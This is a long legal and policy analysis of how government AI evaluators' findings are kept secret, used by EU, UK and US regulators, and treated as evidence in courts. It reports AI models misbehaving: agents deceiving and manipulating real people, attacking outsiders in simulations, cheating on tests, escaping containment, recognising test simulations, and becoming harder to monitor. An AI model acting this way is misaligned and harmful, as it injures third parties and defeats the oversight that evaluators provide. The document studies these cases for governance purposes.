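|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; another secrecy statute; internal government advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal government advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; another secrecy statute; confidential business information |

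The government refused to release any of the records, but its response still gave the public some information. The messages began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently clearing partners for early access before they had finished writing the rules. When Protect Democracy asked for records showing the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft order. Protect Democracy also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, but the index has no record with that description.

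The government claimed it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. This is easier to accept for the threshold on a hacking test than for a definition or a list of eligibility rules. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the pages. American judges can read disputed records in private, so a court could check the claim without making the records public.

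A White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy in terms that seem to conflict with the October reply. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes the spokesperson as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. Officials may have been talking about different documents, or may have classified the framework later, but a judge would have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

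### Arguments for secrecy and for publication

The government mainly argues that disclosure could help attackers. In its October reply, it claimed that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument is strongest for transcripts that show a successful attack or a model helping to design a chemical weapon, because others could copy the methods. There is also a case for withholding the tests, since developers who knew the exact questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and the result would no longer measure the danger.

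Officials also argue that companies need confidentiality. They say the lists of trusted partners came from customer lists that developers supplied in confidence. To justify secrecy, they invoked the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The reasoning is that a company will be more candid about its weaknesses if rivals, customers and people suing it can't read what it discloses.

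Critics mostly accept that attack details should stay secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposed narrowly restricting material that could help an attacker and publishing the definitions and criteria. It mainly argued that an evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claims, which a secret evaluation can't do. It also warned that secrecy invites suspicion whatever the result, since people may attribute an approval to cronyism and a refusal to a political grudge.

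Protect Democracy gave a stronger warning in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. It added that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. The order calls the framework voluntary, so the claim that officials decide on releases may go further than its text. But a developer that has government contracts or fears export controls may not feel free to refuse.

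Other critics care more about competition. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules and smaller developers have not. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the arrangement amounted to a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported that more than two dozen groups on the left and right had written to the White House, saying it had a "fundamental responsibility" to share how the reviews work. People who want strict regulation and people who want almost none both support publication, so it is hard to dismiss the demand as a disguised argument for either position.

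In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. As a compromise, she proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, check the classified work without publishing it. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. A second assessor would add time and cost, and the public would still have to trust it, but two separate bodies are less likely to make or hide the same mistake.

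AISI's record suggests that an evaluator can publish a result without revealing how the model achieved it. Defenders can judge the threat from its run counts for Mythos Preview without seeing the commands the model used. The government's argument about attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold transcripts and test questions, but a poor reason to withhold the names of tested models, the number of tests or the definition of a covered model.

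The argument about candour is harder to judge. CAISI signed up all five major American developers while it was publishing reports, but its harshest reports were about Chinese companies, so this is little evidence of how American ones would react to similar treatment. AISI provides better evidence. In 2026 it published how often five named American models had tried to cheat, and how often GPT-6 Astra had attacked outsiders in simulation. Developers still let it test their new models that autumn, but they could have become less forthcoming without outsiders noticing.

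### British practice

AISI is freer to publish than CAISI now is, but it too decides case by case. In a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, it said it would publish a selection of its results and restrict proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding a finding, but AISI did not promise to publish everything else. If it publishes nothing about a model, readers can't infer that one of those grounds applied.

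AISI's published results have become more specific. In its first set, released in May 2024, it identified five models from major developers only by colour names. By 2026 it was routinely naming models and reporting run counts. It still anonymises models in some joint work, such as the international exercise that labelled two open models E and F.

An anonymous result can show how quickly a field is advancing or whether a testing method works, but it is little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product or a regulator deciding which company to question. It also puts less pressure on the developer of the worst model, because its competitors share the suspicion. The move to named results therefore made AISI's work much more useful to outsiders who rely on it, although it also made each decision to publish more sensitive for the company concerned.

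How much AISI can say about a closed model depends partly on what it has agreed with the developer. The British government has signed general memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are statements of intent, not contracts. The important practical terms are whether the developer sees a draft, whether its changes are limited to correcting errors and removing trade secrets, and whether it can delay or block publication.

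AISI's published work gives some clues to those terms. It reported Astra's simulated attacks 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, and it described Mythos 5's deception of real people within a week of discovering it. The developers either had no power to block these reports or chose not to use it. But the public record would look much the same if a company had a veto and used it only on the worst findings. AISI could settle the question by stating in each report what the developer reviewed and whether it asked for cuts, as some private evaluators already do.

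AISI's publications show that it withholds some information, such as its private hacking tasks and the names of some parties affected by the July incident. The House of Lords exchange about Fable 5 and Mythos took place without a full technical account of the weaknesses in their safeguards, but the public knew that AISI had found a problem and could ask the developer about it.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers AISI because the institute has always been part of a government department, now the Cabinet Office. Anyone can make a request, and the department should normally answer within 20 working days. A person who is refused can complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal.

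The exemptions are wide, however. Information that came from the security agencies, or relates to them, is exempt outright. This could hide much of AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies. Officials can also withhold material to protect national security, commercial interests or research that they intend to publish, but they must first weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. The American exemptions that the White House used have no such general test.

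Information that a developer gave AISI in confidence is exempt from disclosure if the developer could sue for breach of confidence over its release. This exemption covers only information that AISI obtained from someone else, so it would probably protect a description of how Anthropic trained a model, but would not by itself protect a score that AISI measured. It usually would not protect a contract between AISI and a developer either, because the two sides agreed its terms together. The developer would have to argue that disclosure would harm its commercial interests, and the department would then have to weigh the public interest.

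A request for the transcript of a successful attack would almost certainly fail. Outsiders would have a much better chance of getting the names of the released models that AISI has tested, the dates of the tests and a short reason for each unpublished result. This list would work like the American index of withheld records and show how often AISI tests a model without publishing the result.

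## How regulators and legislators can use the findings

Public authorities can use a government evaluator's published findings in three ways. A regulator can treat a finding as a reason to start asking questions or as evidence for a decision, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A legislature can pass a law that gives the finding itself a legal effect.

A regulator needs very little evidence to start an inquiry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". A blog post from AISI meets that standard. If the post turns out to be wrong, the company loses only the time and money it spent answering. To impose a fine or a ban, however, the regulator must establish the facts, show that they meet the test in its own statute and hear the company's reply.

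A finding has automatic legal effect only if a legislature has named the evaluator, the kind of finding and the consequence in advance. California does this for chemicals through Proposition 65, which requires the state to list substances that the World Health Organization's cancer agency has found to cause cancer, and businesses to then warn people about them. The agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and California listed it in 2017. Monsanto objected that the state had handed its power to a foreign body, but a state appeal court upheld the listing. In 2023, however, a federal appeal court blocked the warnings for glyphosate because the science was too disputed for the state to force companies to print them.

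The International Agency for Research on Cancer assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at ordinary doses. An AI law that relied on tests with the safeguards off would have a similar weakness, because those tests show what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm in ordinary use. Transformer pointed out that nobody in the US government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. AISI's findings have no automatic effect either.

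### The European Union's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier models. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), two days before AISI published its incident report.

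| Article of the AI Act | Power | What it requires | How a British or American finding could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a risk | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | It could supply the facts for the alert |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and information | The information is necessary to assess compliance | It could prompt the questions |
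| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model, or the Commission appoints experts to do so | The documents are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | It could justify an evaluation but not replace one |
| 93 | The Commission requests fixes, or restricts, withdraws or recalls the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate | It could be supporting evidence |
| 101 | The Commission fines the company | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance to reply | It could be supporting evidence |

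The scientific panel is the easiest way for an outside finding to reach EU regulators. It has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Issuing an alert takes a simple majority of members, or 31 if all 60 places are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and under Article 90 the panel may include information it has gathered itself. Nothing prevents it from using an AISI report. AISI can't issue an alert or use the formal complaints channel, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) reserves for companies that build products on someone else's model. But one of those companies could cite AISI's finding in its own complaint.

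The Commission can request information from a developer under Article 91 without suspecting wrongdoing. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, which AISI can't impose. The Commission could also ask a developer what AISI or CAISI had privately told the developer about a model, if the Commission needed that information to assess compliance. It might obtain findings that the evaluators never published, though American secrecy agreements could prevent this.

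Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to stop logging what the testers do, so the company can't learn the test questions. AISI has to negotiate for both the access and the limits on logging.

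The Commission could in principle appoint AISI's staff as its experts. It would first have to consider whether they had shared staff or resources with the developer, or had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. AISI's research agreements with developers could therefore be an obstacle, even though AISI needs those agreements for the experience that would make it useful.

Article 93 shows most clearly why a separate European evaluation is needed. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only when its own Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a British or American test can't take its place. The article attaches no such condition to restricting or recalling a model, even though that is a harsher step. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary and appropriate, and it would struggle to do so without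 having tested the model. In an emergency, it can temporarily block a model on a *prima facie* finding, an initial view that the company has probably broken the law.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

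Using these powers takes staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on safety, fewer than half the number of technical staff at AISI. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it has good reason to use other governments' findings to decide what to examine first.

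### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them.

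Some of the requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked what access developers had given outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' recommendations. These questions could make AISI's work useful to the Commission. In Britain, a peer complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 after AISI found weaknesses in its safeguards, and ministers could not compel the company to explain what it had fixed. The Commission can ask Anthropic what it fixed and fine it for a misleading answer.

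Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, and an explanatory recital mentions "internal or independent external testing". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, went further than the text when she described testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, contains a firmer commitment to external evaluation.

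The Commission took a harder line in the autumn. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". On 9 October Virkkunen held a special meeting with the scientific panel. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including some from the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

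In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission was questioning the two companies again. Both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a good argument for publishing incident reports promptly, since a regulator that depends on companies' reports can miss whatever the companies miss.

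In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Commission's inquiries an investigation. Virkkunen was more careful in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were possible later. By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation of its own, no order and no fine. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups urged it to go as far as evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also argued that the EU should check companies' claims for itself, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare.

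The Commission may also face a legal fight over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading protects the people an agent attacks, but it stretches the Act's wording, which defines real-world testing as something a company does deliberately.

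AISI's July incident would be a harder case for the Commission than the Hugging Face incident. AISI designed and ran the test, while the Act places its duties on the company that provides the model. AISI has not named everyone the agents contacted, so outsiders can't tell whether any were in the EU. The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents, which include those that seriously harm health, property or critical infrastructure, and AISI found no lasting harm. The report is therefore a strong reason to ask Anthropic about Mythos 5 but would be weak support for fining the company over the incident.

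### Britain

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but two years later AISI still depended on voluntary access. One peer wanted AISI to be able to delay a launch, which would in effect give its findings automatic legal force. To do that, Parliament would have to decide how strong the evidence must be, how a company could appeal and what AISI would have to disclose.

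In the meantime, AISI's findings reach existing regulators. Transformer describes the institute as feeding into regulatory regimes. Its main partner on hacking, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations but does not regulate them. Most British regulators oversee organisations that use technology, not those that build AI models. After AISI reported that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network, for example, an energy or financial regulator's natural response would have been to ask power companies or banks about their defences. Regulators can do this without a new law and without proving anything about the model. Outsiders would find it hard to trace such questions to AISI's findings, because regulators seldom publish their reasons for asking.

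The July incident shows a limit of this approach. One agent researched real software maintainers to manipulate them, which might interest the data protection regulator. But AISI decided how and why to run the test, so the regulator would probably have to investigate AISI before it investigated Anthropic.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has opened an inquiry into AI developers. An evaluator's finding is most useful to the FTC when it contradicts something a company has told its customers, because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. For example, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were far more likely than those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions, so a company would find it hard to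 defend advertising such an agent as secure.

A finding is less useful if it only seems to conflict with a developer's claim. OpenAI's and AISI's differing results on GPT-6 Astra can both be true, so the FTC would have trouble using them to prove deception. Unfairness is also hard to prove. The FTC must show that consumers suffered substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the benefits did not outweigh it, but most of the known victims of the 2026 incidents were organisations and programmers who had never bought the product.

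California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The law gives a government evaluator's findings no more status than a private evaluator's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. An AISI finding could help show that such a statement was false.

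Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which takes reports from the public too. A model's deception of its own developer counts as such an incident if it is meant to get round the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception of a stranger, such as Mythos 5's, counts only if it results in injury, death or damage on a huge scale.

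New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The office could read AISI's public reports, but developers must still report incidents themselves.

According to Transformer, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would have legal authority over the auditors, but still not over the developers. The draft stalled in 2026 over how far it would override state laws. A narrower bill would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, but would not by itself require any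 other agency to act on its findings.

### A parliamentary inquiry in Australia

Australia's parliament has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, whose agents caused several of the 2026 incidents. Punto Informatico lists Australian websites among the rogue agents' targets that year. A parliamentary committee can take evidence and recommend new laws but can't fine a company, so it can rely on a British or American finding much more freely than a regulator can. Australia's information-sharing agreement with AISI should help Australian experts explain such findings. Under Australian law, courts generally can't use what a witness tells a parliamentary committee to decide whether the witness was honest. This makes it easier for a company to be frank, but a regulator that later wanted to act would have to gather the evidence again.

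### What fairness requires

A regulator that punishes a company has to make the decision itself. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had refused a company permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to allow such digging only if the agriculture minister did not object. The English High Court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision. A regulator that automatically banned every model AISI criticised could be challenged on the same ground unless Parliament had written that rule into law.

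A regulator can give AISI's findings considerable weight, but it must understand them. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. For an AI regulator, this would probably mean reading the technical report, not just the summary, and asking AISI about the test conditions.

European courts examine the evidence fairly closely. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the EU's highest court held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. In *Pfizer* (2002), though, an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU's own scientific committee had not thought the evidence justified one. The court accepted that authorities could act before the science was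 settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they had to give scientific reasons for departing from expert advice.

Under *State Farm* (1983), an American agency must explain the connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeal court criticised an agency for basing rules on data that only the agency had seen. An American regulator could therefore have trouble defending a rule based on CAISI's unpublished results.

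Before the Commission fines a developer, it must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, apart from internal papers, if they keep it secret.

AISI could be reluctant to give the Commission evidence against a developer. Under the Commission's procedural rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees that the developer's side may get access to them. If AISI handed over its private hacking tasks to support a case against OpenAI, OpenAI's outside experts might see them. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, if the harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence, but AISI could not be sure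 in advance that it would. Without the underlying evidence, the Commission would find a published percentage hard to defend, so its best option would often be to repeat the test itself.

### A worked example: the 29% result

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs with its classifiers off. That finding is more than enough for the Commission to justify a request for information. It would not be enough for a decision, because a decision under the Act depends on whether the model poses a systemic risk in the EU, which AISI did not measure.

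To connect the two, the Commission could estimate the number of attacks as *N* × *q* × *a* × (1 − *d*). *N* is the number of tasks customers give Astra agents, *q* is the share of those tasks that resemble AISI's scenarios, *a* is the attack rate in those scenarios and *d* is the share of attacks the safeguards stop. AISI estimated only *a*. The other numbers below are invented.

| | Tasks (*N*) | Share resembling the scenarios (*q*) | Attack rate (*a*) | Share stopped (*d*) | Expected attacks |
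|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk assumptions | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 29.2% | 95% | About 1.5 |
| High-risk assumptions | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 29.2% | 50% | 1,460 |

The two results differ by a factor of 1,000, although both rows use AISI's figure of 29.2%. The statistical uncertainty in that figure hardly matters by comparison. OpenAI holds the best evidence on the other three quantities, so the Commission should first use Article 91 to ask the company how many agents customers run, how many have open internet access and how often the classifiers block an attack.

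If the answers were worrying or incomplete, the AI Office could evaluate Astra itself under Article 92. It would run the scenarios with the classifiers on, as they are for customers, and vary how clearly the instructions limited the task. It would also need a more convincing simulation, because Astra often identified AISI's as a simulation.

OpenAI would then see the preliminary findings and could reply that the scenarios were unrepresentative, that the classifiers would have stopped the attacks, or that the model would behave differently towards real people. The Commission could reject these arguments, but it would have to answer them with evidence. It could cite the July incident to show that the danger isn't purely hypothetical, but this would not prove how Astra behaves, because the incident mainly involved another company's model.

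An order to withdraw Astra because "AISI found a 29% attack rate" would probably fail in court. It would not address systemic risk or the difference between the tested configuration and the one on sale, and it would give OpenAI little to answer except a number. If the AI Office's own evaluation found 3 attacks in 300 runs with the classifiers on, that 1% rate (exact 95% interval 0.2–2.9%) would be much more useful to the Commission, despite being lower. Across many thousands of similar tasks, even a 1% rate could justify requiring OpenAI to strengthen its classifiers or limit agents' internet access.

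## Whether courts will admit the findings and how much weight they carry

A limited web search that excluded case-law databases found no case in which a court or a party had cited an AISI or CAISI finding as evidence, though it could easily have missed an unreported ruling or a filing in a small case. The lawsuit over the White House framework concerns access to government records, not the truth of an evaluator's finding. The lack of cases isn't surprising, because the most serious incidents happened in 2026 and civil claims often take years to reach trial. Until a court rules on an AI finding, the best guide is how judges have treated official reports on air crashes, shipwrecks and disease.

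### Official reports in American federal courts

Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. They exclude it mainly because the other side can't cross-examine a document. AISI's incident report would be hearsay if a claimant used it to prove that an agent had sent her malicious code.

The agent's own messages would probably not be hearsay, because the federal definition covers only statements by a person. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence takes a similar view of AI output in general. Its chair explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. A claimant could therefore show a jury what Mythos 5 wrote, once a witness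 had confirmed that the record was genuine. AISI's summary of those messages could be hearsay, because people wrote it.

Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes a hearsay exception for public records. In a civil case, the exception covers a public office's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation". The opposing party can still keep the findings out by showing that their source or other circumstances make them untrustworthy. A 2014 amendment made clear that the opposing party must prove this.

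The leading case is *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). After a Navy training aircraft crashed and killed both pilots, their spouses sued the manufacturer, Beech, blaming a loss of engine power. A Navy investigator had concluded that the most probable cause was a pilot's failure to keep the proper distance from another aircraft. The spouses objected that this was an opinion, not a factual finding, but the Supreme Court held that the exception also covers conclusions and opinions if they come from a factual investigation and are trustworthy. It left open whether the exception covers legal conclusions. Under *Rainey*, AISI's account of what the agent did and its explanation of why could both be admissible, but a statement that Anthropic had been negligent might not be.

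AISI's capability scores and simulations are less like an air crash report, because they describe a model in general rather than a single event. Their closest precedents are the toxic shock cases of the 1980s. Women who had used certain tampons fell ill, and the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, compared patients with healthy women. In *Kehm v. Procter & Gamble* (1983) and *Ellis v. International Playtex* (1984), federal appeal courts accepted these studies under the public-records exception. The manufacturers could still challenge the methods, but mostly to reduce the studies' weight rather than to exclude them. A CAISI comparison of two models' resistance to hijacking resembles those studies, because in both, government scientists measured a product's risk across many cases.

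### Whether AISI's report fits the exception

CAISI is clearly an American public office, and its mandate includes assessing the capabilities and security weaknesses of AI systems. AISI's position is less certain. The wording of Rule 803(8) is not limited to American offices, and in *United States v. Grady* (1976) a federal appeals court accepted police records from Northern Ireland that listed the serial numbers of seized guns. But those records were routine and required little judgement, while an AISI finding about the causes of an incident requires much more judgement.

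Anthropic could also argue that AISI's investigation was not "legally authorized". No statute created AISI or gave it a duty to investigate incidents, and in July 2026 it was investigating its own test. The claimant would reply that a government department may investigate its own staff's work without a special statute. That seems the better argument, but neither side could be confident without a ruling on a body like AISI. If the exception did not apply, the claimant could still rely on Rule 807, which lets a judge admit other hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness.

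The official notes to the public-records rule suggest four factors for judging trustworthiness: how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing and whether they might have been biased. AISI would do well on speed and skill. It began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had every log from its own side of the test. It held no hearing, so nobody questioned its witnesses on Anthropic's behalf, but courts often admit reports made without a hearing.

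Bias is the most promising ground for challenging the findings, because AISI had a reputation to protect and one of its explanations was the persistence of someone else's model. But the Navy also had an interest in the crash in *Rainey*, since it had operated the aircraft and employed both pilots, and its investigator blamed one of them. AISI likewise reported its own errors, which makes it harder to argue that the whole document is a cover-up.

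Anthropic might have more success arguing that parts of the report were preliminary. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), a federal appeals court excluded memos by staff of the US car safety regulator because they recorded individual employees' views rather than the agency's findings. AISI published its August report as an institution, so a court is less likely to exclude the whole report on that ground. However, AISI wrote that its analysis of what the agent believed was still in progress, and a judge could exclude that passage as unfinished. The October study of Mythos 5 names its researchers, so Anthropic could call it staff opinion, though AISI chose to publish it.

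A review by METR would not fall within the exception on its own, because METR is a private body. Oddly, a claimant might therefore find it harder to put METR's report before a jury than AISI's, even though METR would be more independent.

State courts have their own evidence rules. California's hearsay exception for public records covers a public employee's record of "an act, condition, or event", and courts there have generally kept out investigators' conclusions. Since Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, the choice between state and federal court could determine how much of a report the jury sees.

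### The limit in criminal cases

In a criminal case, Rule 803(8) lets the defendant, but not prosecutors, introduce an agency's investigative findings. For example, a programmer accused of planting malicious code might claim that her AI agent acted alone and offer an AISI finding that an agent can plant such code without being told to.

The Constitution also limits what courts can admit, because it gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with a laboratory certificate alone, and had to let the defendant question the analyst. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that prosecutors could not avoid this requirement by having a second expert tell the jury what the absent analyst had written. Furman reported that lower courts disagree about whether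 an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it to the jury, and that most seem to think the expert may not. A prosecutor who wanted to use a CAISI test result would therefore be wise to call the person who ran the test as a witness.

### Expert witnesses

A claimant who can't get a report admitted can hire an expert to testify about its subject. Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that govern it and how widely experts accept it.

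AISI's published run counts help meet the error-rate factor, because an expert can calculate a confidence interval from them. The other factors are harder to meet because many of AISI's tasks are private and it publishes most of its cyber findings on its own website.

Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. AI safety researchers use AISI's findings, so an expert could probably rely on one even if the judge had excluded the report. But the rule strictly limits what the expert may tell the jury about the report, and an expert who merely read AISI's conclusions aloud would be evading the hearsay rule. The expert would have to apply her own judgement and be ready to explain where she disagreed with AISI.

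### The stalled rule on AI evidence

A proposed Rule 707 would address a different problem. A party might offer an AI system's answer, such as that two faces match, through a witness who typed in the question but knows nothing about how the system works. The rule would require the answer to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony.

The judges' committee opened the proposal to comment in August 2025 and received mixed replies. Many respondents thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought courts should never admit such output without an expert. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and required an expert in all but exceptional cases, but did not put the new draft forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met outside specialists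 again on 15 October, and panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were moving slowly towards shelving the project.

Rule 707 would not govern AISI's findings directly, since AISI's staff write them. It could matter where an evaluator uses a language model to read transcripts. If a party offered only the model's count of suspicious runs, without anyone to explain how accurate it was, the rule would probably apply. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found, and a court would want to hear about that kind of evidence.

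The draft could also give evaluators a new role in court, because the committee's explanatory note lists evaluation by "entities independent of the developer" among the things a judge should consider before admitting AI output. A CAISI finding could then affect a case unrelated to AI safety if one side had used the tested model to analyse documents. But the committee also calls for validation in circumstances similar to the case at hand, and a model's score on hacking tasks would be very weak evidence of whether it had read a set of invoices correctly.

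### English law

Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts no longer exclude evidence because it is hearsay, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. The Act lists factors to consider, including whether the party relying on the evidence could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness, how soon after the event the speaker made the statement, whether the account passed through several people and whether someone edited it. AISI's report would be admissible as a record of events, and Anthropic's complaints about it would mostly affect its weight.

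Opinions are harder to admit because of *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943). A father sued over a collision that had damaged his car. His son, the driver, had died before the trial, so the father tried to rely on the other driver's conviction for careless driving. The Court of Appeal held that the conviction was inadmissible because the criminal court's opinion was irrelevant to the civil case, and the father lost. The Law Reform Committee wrote in 1967 that the decision "offends one's sense of justice", and Parliament reversed it for convictions in 1968. But the rule still applies to the findings of civil courts, coroners and disciplinary tribunals.

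After a Tiger Moth biplane crashed in Dorset in 2011, a court had to decide whether the rule also excluded accident reports. The crash killed a passenger, Orlando Rogers, and injured the pilot, Scott Hoyle. Rogers's family sued, alleging that Hoyle had attempted a loop at a dangerously low height without proper training. Hoyle blamed a jammed rudder pedal. The family relied on a report by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, and Hoyle asked the court to exclude it.

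In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle*, Leggatt (2013) admitted the whole accident report, which he divided into statements of fact, expert opinions on technical matters and the investigators' findings about what had happened. The facts were admissible even as hearsay, and the technical opinions were admissible because experts had given them. He treated the findings as expert opinion too, since the investigators drew on their experience of earlier accidents. An expert investigator's findings can therefore be evidence, but one court's findings are not evidence in another because a judge must decide solely on the evidence the parties present.

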